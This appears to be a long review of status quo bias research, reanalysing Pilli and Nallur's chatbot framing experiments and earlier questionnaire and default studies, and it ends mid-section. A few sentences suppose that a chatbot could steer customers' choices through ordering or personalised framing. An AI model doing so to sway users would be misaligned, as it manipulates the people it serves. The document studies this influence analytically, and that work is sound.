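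These explanations are hard to separate with enrolment records. Newcomers may also differ from colleagues of the same age in their health or family circumstances. *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes*, which reports a laboratory experiment on health insurance, notes that search costs, information costs and too many options can confound the status-quo effect in field data, while an experimenter can control them.

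The pension data have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. About 850,000 people, mostly university teachers, divided their contributions between TIAA, a fund of bonds, loans and property, and CREF, a fund of shares. They could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost. In a survey, only 28% had ever done so, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that fewer than 2.5% did so in a given year.

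So switching costs explain little here, apart from the effort of thinking about the choice. But new and existing members chose similarly. Among people in their thirties, 49% of new members and 48% of existing members split their money evenly. Larger differences appeared only among older members. At 60 and over, 38% of new members put everything in TIAA, compared with 33% of existing members.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser present both the health plan data and the pension data as evidence of a substantial bias. The pension data are much weaker evidence, because newcomers' preferences hardly changed over the years. Members who rarely changed their pension split may still have liked it. But only a third of the members surveyed considered their original split an informed choice, and a quarter called it a guess, which means that many were keeping a split they had never thought through.

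Samuelson and Zeckhauser also noted that the pension company's annual statement projected each member's retirement income using only their current split. They thought that showing projections for several splits, without marking the current one, might reduce the bias substantially. That would be neutral presentation for people who have a real status quo, which the experiments with invented jobs and budgets don't test.

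### Repeating the experiment online

Xiao and colleagues knew of no earlier replication of the 1988 experiments that was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. They estimated that the original tests had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. For their own study, they recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first phase, 311 people answered the budget and car questions. A year later, 316 people answered those questions as well as the investment and job questions.

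They used only the four-option versions. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's h, and each row covers all four options in a question.

| Question | Status quo against non-status-quo | Status quo against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, first phase | 0.44 or more | 0.19 to 0.57 |
| Budget, second phase | 0.46 or more | 0.29 or more |
| Investments | 0.16 to 0.47 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Teaching jobs | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
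| Car colour, both phases | 0.46 or less | 0.41 or less |

Xiao and colleagues count the budget, investment and job questions as successful replications. The budget result is the most convincing because, in both phases, people chose every option significantly more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative to the status quo. Compared with neutral presentation, six of the eight differences were still significant.

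The investment results replicated less clearly. All four investments came out in the predicted order, but neither comparison was significant for the moderate-risk or high-risk company. Xiao and colleagues also accepted a non-significant result if its margin of error included the 1988 estimate, which is a lenient test because a small study has a wide margin of error. About 63 people saw each version, so a comparison between status-quo and neutral wording had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if h was about 0.5 or more. The investment effects could easily be real but too small for this study to detect.

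A reviewer pointed out that the study's original sample-size calculation was inadequate, and a better one gave 355 people. The researchers also found an error in the second questionnaire after collecting the data. Leaving out the affected answers, along with those they had planned to exclude, made no major difference to the results.

The car question failed to replicate. In the first phase, participants did not choose any colour significantly more often when it was the status quo than when another colour was. In the second phase, they chose red and tan significantly more often as the status quo, but chose silver more often when another colour was the status quo. One reason Xiao and colleagues suggest is that most people already know which colours they like.

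A simpler explanation for why the four-colour result did not reappear is that it was already out of line with Samuelson and Zeckhauser's other 1988 results. They found a significant effect for every colour when people chose among four. With only silver and red, the effect was 4 points, and with only tan and white it was 12 points in the wrong direction. With three colours, people chose silver slightly less often when it was the status quo (50%) than under neutral presentation (53%).

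Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the water, office or airline questions, or any version with two options, the format Pilli and Nallur's chatbot uses. No later direct replication by questionnaire seems to have filled these gaps.

### The bias in other settings

Laboratory studies have addressed one weakness of the questionnaires, which is that nothing depended on the answers. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020) had each participant make a single choice between two or three money lotteries, and found strong evidence of status quo bias. Some participants also seemed to change their attitude to risk. Participants reported focusing on the size of the biggest prize when the risky lottery was the default, and on the chance of winning it when there was no default.

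Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, found the bias when one lottery had known odds and the other had unknown odds, but not when both were of the same kind. They suggest that people favour the status quo more when the options are dissimilar. This could help explain the weak effect for the moderate-risk and high-risk companies, since both had known odds in the questionnaire. It fits less easily with the strong bias that Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou found for choices under known risks, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

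Some studies use "status quo bias" to mean something much broader. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) asked Americans whether various real drugs should be legal, and whether invented drugs with matching effects and harms should be. Support for legal drugs was typically 39 percentage points higher than for their invented equivalents, while support for illegal drugs was about 13 points lower. Telling people how harmful experts considered alcohol and tobacco shrank the gap for those two by about a third. But people know alcohol from parties and family dinners, and have no such experience with an invented drug. The 39-point gap therefore reflects habit, experience and culture as well as legal status, and is weak evidence of how much a chatbot could change a choice by calling one option current.

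## Experiments in which a chatbot presents the choice

Pilli and Nallur put three of the 1988 questions into a chat: the road-safety budget, the inherited investment and the teaching job. They reported on 756 recruits in March 2025, and two papers from early 2026 cover a sample of 1,100. These three papers provide most of the direct evidence on status-quo framing by a chatbot.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about $8 an hour. Of the 1,100 people in the 2026 sample, 778 lived in the United Kingdom, 308 in the United States and 14 in Ireland. Half were women, and the average age was about 42. They were a more varied group than the economics students of 1988.

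Each person answered one version of one of the three questions. About half first had a conversation designed to be mentally demanding. The results below come from the others, 544 people in the 2026 sample, who had a simple conversation.

The simple conversation had six yes-or-no questions, one of which was an attention check that told people to type "I don't know". In 2025, people in the simple condition took 54 seconds on average to respond to the scenario.

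In the example instructions they published, Pilli and Nallur told GPT-4o mini to present each question exactly as written, ask again if the person didn't choose, and not ask for reasons. They also let it "engage briefly with any related followups", so the conversations may have differed.

### Counts that don't match the statistics

In the main results table of Pilli and Nallur's February 2026 paper, 26 of 51 people (51%) chose the 60/40 budget when it was the status quo, 14 of 60 (23%) chose it under neutral presentation, and 10 of 73 (14%) chose it when the even split was the status quo. For the job at College A, the corresponding counts were 49 of 70 (70%), 42 of 76 (55%) and 27 of 51 (53%). As predicted, people chose each option most often when it was the status quo and least often when the alternative was. The published effect sizes are h = 0.79 for the budget and 0.47 for the jobs.

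But these values don't follow from the counts. Comparing the 60/40 budget's share as the status quo with its share in the non-status-quo position gives h = 0.83, and the same comparison for College A gives 0.35. A simple significance test on the College A counts gives p of about 0.055, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The investment counts differ much more from the published effect size. According to the table, 74% of people stayed with the moderate-risk company when it was the status quo, and 78% stayed with the high-risk company when that company was the status quo. This would be a very large effect (h = 1.09), but the published h is 0.09, and Pilli and Nallur write that the framing did not influence this choice.

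The appendix suggests that, for each question, the counts for the two options were swapped in one of the status-quo groups. Another possible explanation, though a less simple one, is that the researchers compared the two staying rates with each other, which does give 0.79, 0.47 and 0.09 on the printed counts. That would be a serious mistake, since this comparison doesn't measure the effect of framing.

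The appendix includes the accuracy of language models that Pilli and Nallur used to guess each participant's choice. In some groups, a model guessed the same option for everyone, so its accuracy equals the share of people who chose that option. For people whose inheritance was in the high-risk company, GPT-4.1 guessed that everyone would choose the moderate-risk one, and it was right 78% of the time. So 42 of the 54 people left the high-risk company, whereas in the main table 42 stayed with it. The same method shows where the other two questions went wrong:

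| Current option in the affected group | People who kept it, as printed | People who kept it, from the appendix | h from printed counts | h from corrected counts | Published h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 26 of 51 | 25 of 51 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| College B | 24 of 51 | 27 of 51 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| High-risk company | 42 of 54 | 12 of 54 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The corrected counts and the h values calculated from them are recalculations, not figures that Pilli and Nallur published, but results in their papers support them. Their January 2026 paper, which uses the same answers, gives p-values of 0.014 for the jobs and 0.666 for the investments. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives the same values when run on the corrected counts. In the 2025 paper, only 9 of 42 people stayed with the high-risk company. Pilli and Nallur have posted the anonymised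 data on Zenodo, an open research archive, so anyone can check the counts against the individual answers.

The correction slightly lowers the status-quo effect for the budget, from 37 points to 35, and raises it for the jobs from 17 points to 23. In the printed counts, College B's share rose only from 45% to 47% when it was presented as the current job. The correction changes that 47% to 53%.

For the investments, the correction turns an apparently huge effect into one of −4 points. People chose each company slightly less often when it was the status quo than when the other one was. The published h of 0.09 should be negative. With the sign corrected, the 95% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.29 and excludes the 1988 estimate of 0.38, whereas the published interval, from −0.28 to 0.46, includes it. Both studies could still reflect the same small effect, because the 1988 estimate was itself very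 uncertain.

The published intervals also need checking, because the three papers calculate them inconsistently. For the job question, the interval around h is 0.28 to 0.64 in the January paper and 0.11 to 0.83 in the February paper's main table, although both papers use the same people. The standard formula gives the wider interval. The intervals in the 2025 paper are too wide. Its interval for the budget is −0.13 to 1.58, which includes zero even though the p-value is 0.002. The standard formula gives 0.29 to 1.15.

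### The change from neutral presentation

The table compares the status-quo wording with neutral presentation for all three questions, using the corrected counts. The last column shows the change predicted by the rule Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to their 1988 results. Under that rule, the status-quo option gains 17% of the people who would not choose it when the options are presented neutrally.

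| Option | Neutral | As the status quo | Change in points | Change predicted by the 1988 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 14 of 60 (23%) | 25 of 51 (49%) | +26 | +13 |
| 50/50 budget | 46 of 60 (77%) | 63 of 73 (86%) | +10 | +4 |
| College A | 42 of 76 (55%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | +15 | +8 |
| College B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 27 of 51 (53%) | +8 | +9 |
| Moderate-risk company | 37 of 51 (73%) | 43 of 58 (74%) | +2 | +5 |
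| High-risk company | 14 of 51 (27%) | 12 of 54 (22%) | −5 | +12 |

On average, an option gained 9 points when the chatbot presented it as the status quo, close to the 8.5 that the rule predicts. The two figures agree partly by luck, because the budget options gained about twice as much as predicted and the investments gained nothing overall.

The rule also predicts a status-quo effect of 17 points for every question. The measured effects are 35 points for the budget question (95% interval about 20 to 51), 23 for the jobs question (6 to 40) and −4 for the investments question (−19 to 12). Only the interval for the jobs question includes 17. The difference between the budget and investments effects is unlikely to be due to chance, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the question.

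The rule also predicts that the less popular option in each pair gains more. The budget results fit this, but the job and investment results don't. The groups had 50 to 76 people, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

Of the six changes from neutral presentation, only the 26-point gain for the 60/40 budget is statistically significant on a simple test (p of about 0.005). The next closest is the 15-point gain for College A (p of about 0.07). Pilli and Nallur's main tests compare the two status-quo groups with each other, where the differences are larger. The evidence that a chatbot's wording matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that status-quo wording changes choices compared with a neutral list.

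One of the three questions showed no effect, so Pilli and Nallur's conclusion that status-quo framing by a chatbot is "reliably triggering status quo effects" is too strong. They also point out that the budget effect of h = 0.79 closely matches the 0.78 found in 1988, but the 1988 estimate was very imprecise, so such a close match means little.

For the jobs, the effect was 59 points in 1988 and 23 in the chat. Pilli and Nallur, who found an even smaller effect in 2025, suggest that mostly British participants may not have had strong preferences about places in the United States. But under most theories, people without strong preferences should be easier to sway. Under neutral presentation, the chat participants split 55 to 45 between the colleges, compared with 74 to 26 in 1988, so the framing should have swayed them more. A simpler explanation is that the 1988 result was unusually large,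 even for that study.

### The 2025 results

The 2025 experiment used the same three questions, with 40 to 42 people in each group after the simple conversation. The counts and effect sizes in that paper are consistent.

| Option | As the status quo | Neutral | Non-status-quo position | h | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 16 of 41 (39%) | 12 of 42 (29%) | 4 of 42 (10%) | 0.72 | 0.002 |
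| College A | 25 of 41 (61%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 21 of 41 (51%) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Moderate-risk company | 32 of 42 (76%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 33 of 42 (79%) | −0.06 | 0.79 |

Only the budget effect was significant. People chose College A more often when it was the current job than under neutral presentation, but they also chose it slightly more often when College B was the current job, whereas status quo bias predicts they would choose it less. Pilli and Nallur write in their abstract that their results "aligned with previous studies in two out of three simple-task scenarios". This overstates the agreement, because the job effect was small and not significant, while the 1988 effect for the same pair was very large.

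The budget results also show that comparisons with neutral presentation are unstable in groups this small. In 2025, the 60/40 split gained 10 points over neutral when it was the status quo, and the even split gained 19. In the 2026 figures, the 60/40 split had the larger gain, 26 points against 10 for the even split. The overall effect for the budget was similar both times, at 29 and 35 points.

### Two experiments or one?

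The January and February 2026 papers use the same status-quo data. For every group, the number of people and their average age, sex and country are the same in both papers. Pilli and Nallur's January paper includes 1,648 people, but only 1,100 of them saw status-quo questions. The other 548 were in a separate experiment on other kinds of framing, such as describing a rescue plan by lives saved or lives lost.

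This dataset probably includes most of the 2025 participants. The 2025 and 2026 papers share a preregistration and an ethics approval number. The planned sample was 756 people, but Pilli and Nallur write that they "collected a larger sample to ensure robustness", reaching 1,256 before exclusions, exactly 500 more than in 2025. For every option in every group, the corrected 2026 count is at least as large as the 2025 count, as it should be if the researchers added people to the 2025 sample.

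None of the papers states that the samples overlap, and the figures on outside help fit an overlap less well. In 2025, nobody reported using outside help such as pen and paper, but the researchers excluded 63 people from the 2026 analysis for doing so. If that analysis includes the 2025 participants, all 63 must have been among the 500 newcomers, which is possible but a surprisingly high proportion. The researchers also excluded 19 people for invalid answers, 40 who couldn't recall the scenario and 49 who had seen it before. Some people must have been in more than one of these groups, because the total excluded was 156.

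If the samples do overlap, the 2026 budget result is not an independent replication of the 2025 one, and a few added participants made the job effect significant. Subtracting the 2025 counts from the corrected 2026 counts leaves 29 added participants whose current job was at College A, 24 of whom stayed, and 10 whose current job was at College B, 3 of whom chose College A. The status-quo effect among these added participants is 53 percentage points, compared with 10 in the 2025 sample. The subtraction is approximate because the researchers used different exclusion rules in the two analyses, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

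The papers don't make clear when Pilli and Nallur decided to expand the sample. If researchers check their results and add participants when an effect isn't yet significant, they are more likely to get a significant result by chance, and the usual p-value doesn't account for this. The p-value of 0.014 for the jobs may therefore be too low. The budget effect was already strong in the planned sample, so this concern hardly affects it.

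### Groups that differed before the choice

The investment groups in the 2026 sample differed more than expected under random assignment. Women made up 45 of the 58 people whose inheritance was in the moderate-risk company, but only 10 of the 54 whose inheritance was in the high-risk company. Properly random assignment would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million. The moderate-risk group also had 31 Americans, compared with 7 in the high-risk group.

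Pilli and Nallur describe the assignment as random, and the papers don't explain the imbalance. They may have filled some groups at different times, when different people were using Prolific. The uneven group sizes, from 51 to 76 people, would fit this.

The imbalance probably didn't hide a status-quo effect. It would have made the framing look more powerful than it was if women in this sample preferred the safer company, but could have hidden an effect if they preferred the riskier one. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for sex, age and country, and still shows no significant effect. However, a model can't separate the influence of sex from that of the framing very precisely when nearly all the women are in one group and nearly all the men are in the other, so the investment result is weaker evidence than its group sizes suggest.

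The budget and job results are more secure in this respect. Women made up about half of both status-quo groups for each question, and the two job groups had similar shares of Americans, 24% and 25%. The comparison between the job groups and the neutral group is less reliable, because people in the neutral group averaged 46 years old, while those whose current job was at College B averaged 37 or 38.

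### How much of the text changes

Besides naming a current option, the status-quo versions change other parts of the text, and how much they change differs between the questions.

In the job question, the descriptions of both colleges stay the same in every version. The budget question changes much more. Its neutral version gives the percentages for both options. When 60/40 is the current budget, the options become "Maintain present budget amounts for the programs" and "Decrease auto program by 10% and raise highway program by like amount". The second option is no longer labelled as an even split, so people have to work out that moving ten percentage points would produce one. Some may have read "by 10%" as a tenth of the auto program's budget, which would lead to a split of 54/46.

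People may like the even split partly because it is obviously fair. When the 60/40 split is current, the wording hides this fairness by presenting the even split as a cut to a safety program. This may partly explain the 26-point gain for the 60/40 split, the only significant change from neutral presentation. An experimenter could test this by wording the options as "Keep the current split of 60/40" and "Change to a split of 50/50".

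The investment question has a different problem. In the status-quo versions, the person inherits "a portfolio of cash and securities", with a significant portion in one of the companies, and can keep that investment or invest in the other company. Because the portfolio also contains cash, the text doesn't make clear that they would have to sell the first investment to buy the second. Participants might therefore have seen little conflict between keeping what they had and choosing something new, which could have weakened the effect.

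The companies also differ greatly in expected return. Based on the chances given in the question, it is 9% over the year for the moderate-risk company and 28% for the high-risk one. Most people still chose the moderate-risk company in every version. A strong preference for safety could leave few people undecided enough for the framing to sway them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people preferred the even budget split just as strongly and the framing made a large difference there.

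The budget effect was 12 points larger than the job effect, as it should be if people take the commission's current budget as a hint about what works. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the changes in wording could also explain it.

List order could also have added to the effects, since the chatbot always put the status-quo option first. But the investment results suggest that order did not matter much, because the status-quo option gained nothing there despite coming first. The published tables combine the two orders of the neutral version. Separating them would give a direct estimate of the order effect, but a rough one, because only about 25 to 38 people saw each order if the researchers divided the groups evenly.

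### What the chatbot itself adds

As in the 1988 experiments, none of these choices had consequences. Participants typed their answers after less than a minute's thought about an invented situation. People deciding about a real pension or job might be more attached to what they had, but they would also have more reason to think carefully, which could offset that attachment.

A more basic limit is that Pilli and Nallur randomly assigned people to different wordings but presented every choice through a chatbot. The experiments can therefore show whether the wording changes choices in a chat, but not whether it changes them more or less than it would on an ordinary web page.

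Comparing the chat results with earlier questionnaires can't fill this gap. The earlier participants were a different mix of people, and those in the 2021 replication by Xiao and colleagues chose among four options instead of two. If the effect in a chat is smaller, the cause could be the chatbot, the people, the number of options or chance. Similar effects would be just as hard to interpret, because one difference could cancel out another.

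A direct test would randomly assign people from the same pool to a chat or a plain page, each with a neutral version and both status-quo versions. The chatbot's contribution would be the status-quo effect in the chat minus the effect on the page. Like the tests proposed for the competing theories, this one would need thousands of participants.

Even this test would cover only a scripted chatbot, which doesn't use anything the person has told it. A chatbot that had been told about a user's actual job could describe it in the user's own words, remind them what they said they liked about it, or answer questions about the alternative. Any of these could change how strongly people favor the status quo. Pilli and Nallur's design deliberately excludes all three.

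## Experiments on a demanding conversation before the choice

The other 556 people in the 2026 sample had the demanding conversation before making the choice. Pilli and Nallur expected this to strengthen the status-quo effect.

Their reasoning comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Comparing two jobs feature by feature takes slow, deliberate thinking, so someone who is partly distracted may skip it and keep what they have. *Strengthening HIV and HIV co‐morbidity care in low‐ and middle‐income countries* makes a similar argument about clinics. Leaving things as they are needs no active decision, so health workers who have already made many decisions that day may not get round to recommending an HIV test. The paper suggests this may help explain why vaccination rates fall during the day, though they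 could also fall because appointments run late.

In a clinic, keeping the status quo means doing nothing, but chat users have to type an answer whichever option they choose, so the status quo can save them only the effort of thinking. *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* gives three explanations for default effects: saved effort, an implied recommendation and loss aversion. The last two don't depend on mental fatigue.

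Mental effort could even weaken the effect. Some people might not notice which budget is the current one. Others might answer at random, which would move every group towards an even split. If a tenth of participants answered at random, a status-quo effect of 35 points would shrink to about 32.

### Four artists and three numbers

In the example instructions that Pilli and Nallur published for the complex dialogue, the chatbot first asks the same kind of yes-or-no questions as in the simple one and then moves on to comparisons. In the music version, it describes four artists, most of them by reference to earlier ones:

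| Artist | Description | Shows | Pay per show | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Given in numbers | 3 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Second | Twice as many shows as the first, same pay and rating | 6 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Third | As many shows as the second, half the first's pay, the first's rating | 6 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Fourth | As many shows as the second, the third's pay, two stars fewer than the first | 6 | 1,000 | 2 |

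The participant sees only the descriptions and has to work out the rest. Each time a new artist appears, the chatbot asks which one the person prefers and why. It then tells them to remember the fourth artist's details and changes the subject to the budget, the investment or the job. Someone following the instructions has to keep 6, 1,000 and 2 in mind while choosing between the colleges. (The appendix also lists the fourth artist's rating as one star below the first's, so it isn't clear whether 2 or 3 counted as the right answer.) Other participants compare homes, streaming services, calendar apps, banks or messaging apps in the same way.

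Participants did find the complex dialogue harder. On the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, their average rating of mental demand was 1.97 for the simple dialogue and 3.28 for the complex one, a large gap of 1.08 standard deviations. Ratings of effort rose from 2.00 to 2.98. An average reply took 15 seconds in the simple dialogue and 28 in the complex one.

It is less clear whether people were still short of attention when they chose, because the arithmetic was over by then and they could stop rehearsing the three numbers. People who remembered the details better reported more mental demand, but the correlation was only 0.105, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

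Pilli and Nallur reported in 2025 that participants also took longer over the choice itself, with 76 seconds on the scenario after the complex dialogue and 54 after the simple one. They later remembered the scenario about equally well. Pilli and Nallur see the extra time as a sign of greater effort, but it is unexpected if load makes people fall back on a quick, intuitive answer. Some participants may have used the time to make up for their divided attention, which a time limit would have prevented.

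The complex dialogue was also longer, so, as Pilli and Nallur acknowledge, any difference between the groups could come from boredom or fatigue as well as mental load.

### Little change in the effect

In the main table of Pilli and Nallur's February 2026 paper, 28 of 59 people chose the 60/40 budget after the complex dialogue when it was the status quo, compared with 14 of 70 under neutral presentation and 10 of 64 when the even split was the status quo. The corresponding counts for the job at College A were 50 of 70, 46 of 80 and 28 of 49. These counts give an h between the two status-quo framings of 0.71 for the budget and 0.30 for the jobs. The printed counts for the simple dialogue give 0.83 and 0.35, so the effect appears slightly weaker after the complex dialogue.

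These counts have the same problem as those for the simple dialogue, and they match the published effect sizes, to within about 0.01, after the same correction. The corrected counts and the h values below are again recalculations, not published figures:

| Option | As the status quo | Neutral | Non-status-quo position | h after complex dialogue | h after simple dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
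| 60/40 budget | 31 of 59 (53%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| College A | 50 of 70 (71%) | 46 of 80 (58%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Moderate-risk company | 41 of 51 (80%) | 42 of 57 (74%) | 44 of 56 (79%) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

With the correction, all three effects are slightly stronger after the complex dialogue. The average increase is 0.09 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.38). The data show no clear increase whichever counts are right, but they can't rule out a modest one.

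Pilli and Nallur also conclude that load made no difference, although they didn't test this directly in their main analysis. Instead, they fitted separate statistical models to the people who had the simple dialogue and those who had the complex one. The adjusted odds ratio for the jobs is 2.35 in the first model and 5.20 in the second, but the estimates are so imprecise that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. For the budget, the odds ratio falls from about 8 to about 5.

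### The "consistent" shift of 2025

Pilli and Nallur had been more positive in their 2025 abstract, where they wrote that complexity "consistently shifted effect-sizes toward our hypothesis". The effect size rose from 0.72 to 0.80 for the budget, from 0.20 to 0.25 for the jobs and from −0.06 to 0.24 for the investments.

If load had no effect, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. The largest change, 0.30, has a margin of error of about ±0.62. Pilli and Nallur report that the interval around the effect for the budget excluded zero only after the complex dialogue. But with the standard formula, both intervals exclude zero.

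The two papers' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do. The 2026 data probably include most of the 2025 participants, and the average increase in h went from 0.14 to 0.09 as the sample grew. The researchers mainly changed how they described a small, uncertain difference.

### How much the experiments could have missed

Pilli and Nallur wrote in 2025 that they mainly wanted to compare effect sizes between conditions. But they planned for 42 people per group, which is enough to detect a single effect of about 0.6 but not a difference of that size between two effects. With n people in each group, the standard errors are

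- for one effect, √(2/n)
- for the difference between two effects, √(4/n)

An experiment needs about 87 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that load changes the effect by 0.6. A smaller change is more plausible, and detecting a change of 0.3 takes about 350 people per group, or 1,400 for one question, but the plan provided 168.

Even the larger 2026 groups had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least about 0.7. For the budget, a change that large would mean that load raised the share keeping the 60/40 split from 49% to about 82%, with no change in the group whose current budget was the even split. Failing to find an interaction in groups of this size is therefore only weak evidence against smaller changes.

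### Combining the two dialogues

If load makes little difference, the people who had the complex dialogue can serve as extra participants for the main comparison, between status-quo wording and neutral presentation. This table adds the corrected counts for both dialogues together:

| Option | Neutral | As the status quo | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 28 of 130 (22%) | 56 of 110 (51%) | +29 | below 0.001 |
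| 50/50 budget | 102 of 130 (78%) | 117 of 137 (85%) | +7 | 0.14 |
| College A | 88 of 156 (56%) | 99 of 140 (71%) | +14 | 0.01 |
| College B | 68 of 156 (44%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | +11 | 0.07 |
| Moderate-risk company | 79 of 108 (73%) | 84 of 109 (77%) | +4 | 0.50 |
| High-risk company | 29 of 108 (27%) | 24 of 110 (22%) | −5 | 0.39 |

In these larger groups, the gains for College A and the 60/40 budget are both significant. The average gain is 10 points, close to the 9 points for the simple dialogue.

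The job result still depends heavily on the people who seem to have joined the sample after 2025. By the same approximate subtraction as before, 50 of the 59 added participants who worked at College A stayed, and 5 of the 19 who worked at College B moved to College A. The status-quo effect among them is 58 points, compared with 11 in the 2025 sample. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, and the papers don't explain it.

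### The claim that load increases bias

The results table in Pilli and Nallur's January 2026 paper lists "No Interaction" for all three status-quo questions. The abstract's statement that cognitive load "selectively, but significantly, increased the effect of the biases" refers to the paper's separate experiment on other kinds of framing.

The largest increase came from a question about 100 people stranded in a tunnel. One plan saves 25 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Half the participants read the plans in terms of lives saved ("25 people will be saved") and half in terms of deaths ("75 people will die"). The effect of this wording was h = 0.21 after the simple dialogue and 0.73 after the complex one.

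The effect also rose, from 0.23 to 0.57, in a question about choosing between driving and public transport, shown with or without a note about carbon emissions. That note adds information, whereas the tunnel question changes only the wording. In the third question, which gave the distances to two restaurants in miles or in minutes, the effect fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

The paper's intervals are too narrow here as well, which affects the test for a change. For the tunnel question after the simple dialogue, the interval barely includes zero, which would normally mean a p-value of about 0.05, but the paper reports 0.39. The standard formula gives a p-value for the increase of about 0.08 for the tunnel question and 0.26 for the transport question, so neither increase is significant.

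It is also unclear whether load affects framing more than it affects status quo bias. The average increase across the three framing questions is 0.22, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.56, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the status-quo questions.

If the difference is real, a weaker manipulation can't explain it, because the complex dialogue raised mental demand less in the framing experiment (d = 0.85) than in the status-quo one. A better explanation may be that some careful thought can undo the tunnel framing. If 25 of 100 people are saved, 75 die, and anyone who works this out can see that the two versions describe the same plan. Mental load could interfere with that step. The job question has no such step, because working at College A and having just graduated are different situations.

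### Other nudges and longer lists

Research on other nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented without removing any options, also gives little reason to expect a stronger effect. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, reports that most studies found them about as effective under conditions meant to encourage System 1 thinking, such as mental load or time pressure, as without them. This evidence is indirect because the review covers many kinds of nudge. Small studies of those nudges could also miss modest changes, as the chatbot experiments could.

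Pilli and Nallur suspect that choosing between two options was too easy for load to matter, though they call this explanation speculative. It fits Dean and colleagues' theory of limited attention, which predicts a stronger bias with longer lists. Someone trying to remember three numbers can still read about two colleges, but with a dozen pension funds, they might read about only their current fund and one or two others. An experimenter could test this by putting the same two conversations before a short list and a long one.

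In ordinary use, the demanding part of a conversation is also more likely to be about the choice itself. A chatbot might say that one fund has half the fees of a second and the same risk as a third, then ask whether the customer wants to keep their current fund. That would make the alternatives harder to understand but not the current fund, whereas remembering a musician's pay makes both colleges equally hard to think about.

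## Experiments on defaults and recommendations in conversation

Besides describing an option as current, a chatbot can make it the default or recommend it. It sets a default by writing "I'll put your contributions in the bond fund unless you tell me otherwise", even if the customer is new and has no current fund, and makes a recommendation by writing "I'd choose the bond fund".

Outside the laboratory the default and the status quo often coincide, and some well-known experiments on defaults have tested both at once.

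### Light bulbs already in the ceiling

In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) asked people to imagine that builders had just finished remodelling their home. The head contractor says the new light fixtures contain 18 incandescent bulbs, which cost $9 in total, and asks if these are all right or if the person would prefer efficient compact fluorescent bulbs for $54. Other participants read that the fluorescent bulbs were already installed. There was no labour charge for switching.

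In the first experiment, with 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when the builders had installed those, compared with 20.2% when the builders had installed fluorescent ones. In the second, with 126 people, the shares were 46.5% and 23.6%. Both gaps are about 23 percentage points (Cohen's h of about 0.5). Neither experiment had a neutral group.

Dinner and colleagues call the installed bulbs the default, but they are at least as much the status quo, since they are already in the house and the contractor is waiting for an answer.

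The researchers also looked for the cause of the effect. They asked participants whether they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want them to, and agreement didn't predict who kept the installed bulb. This is weak evidence against hints as the cause, since people may follow a hint without noticing. Speed didn't predict who kept the installed bulb either. In the second experiment, the faster half of participants took 23 seconds on average and kept it 57% of the time, while the slower half took 64 seconds and kept it 62% of the time. If people kept the bulb mainly to avoid thinking, the faster half should have kept it more often.

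The thoughts participants listed predicted their choices much better. In the first experiment, 9.3% of people whose first thoughts favoured fluorescent bulbs chose incandescent ones, compared with 59.5% of the others. This fits the theory that the first reasons people think of crowd out later ones. But someone who already prefers a bulb will probably think of its advantages first, so the preference could come before the thoughts.

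A third experiment, also with 126 people, therefore controlled the order in which participants listed their reasons. Some first listed reasons for fluorescent bulbs and against incandescent ones, and the others began with the opposite list. The choices of the two installation groups differed by 39 points when people began with reasons for the installed bulb, but by only 7 points, which was not significant, when they began with reasons for the other bulb. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect.

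This conclusion is too strong, because each comparison changes both the installed bulb and the order in which people thought about the bulbs. The 39-point gap is between people with incandescent bulbs and people with fluorescent bulbs, when each group thought about its installed bulb first. It is therefore the sum of the two effects, while the 7-point gap is the difference between them. If the 7-point gap favoured the installed bulb, the installed bulb shifted choices by 23 points on average and the order by 16. If it favoured the other bulb, the installed bulb shifted choices by 16 points and the order by 23. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 17 points.

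If the installed bulb influenced people only through the order of their thoughts, controlling that order would have removed the bulb's influence. The 39-point gap would then have reversed to about 39 points in the other direction, but the actual result was far from that. The order of thoughts probably matters, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

A chatbot could easily influence that order. If it asks "What do you like about the bond fund?" before mentioning any other fund, it might shift the customer's choice even if the list that follows is neutral.

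### A design that separates the two

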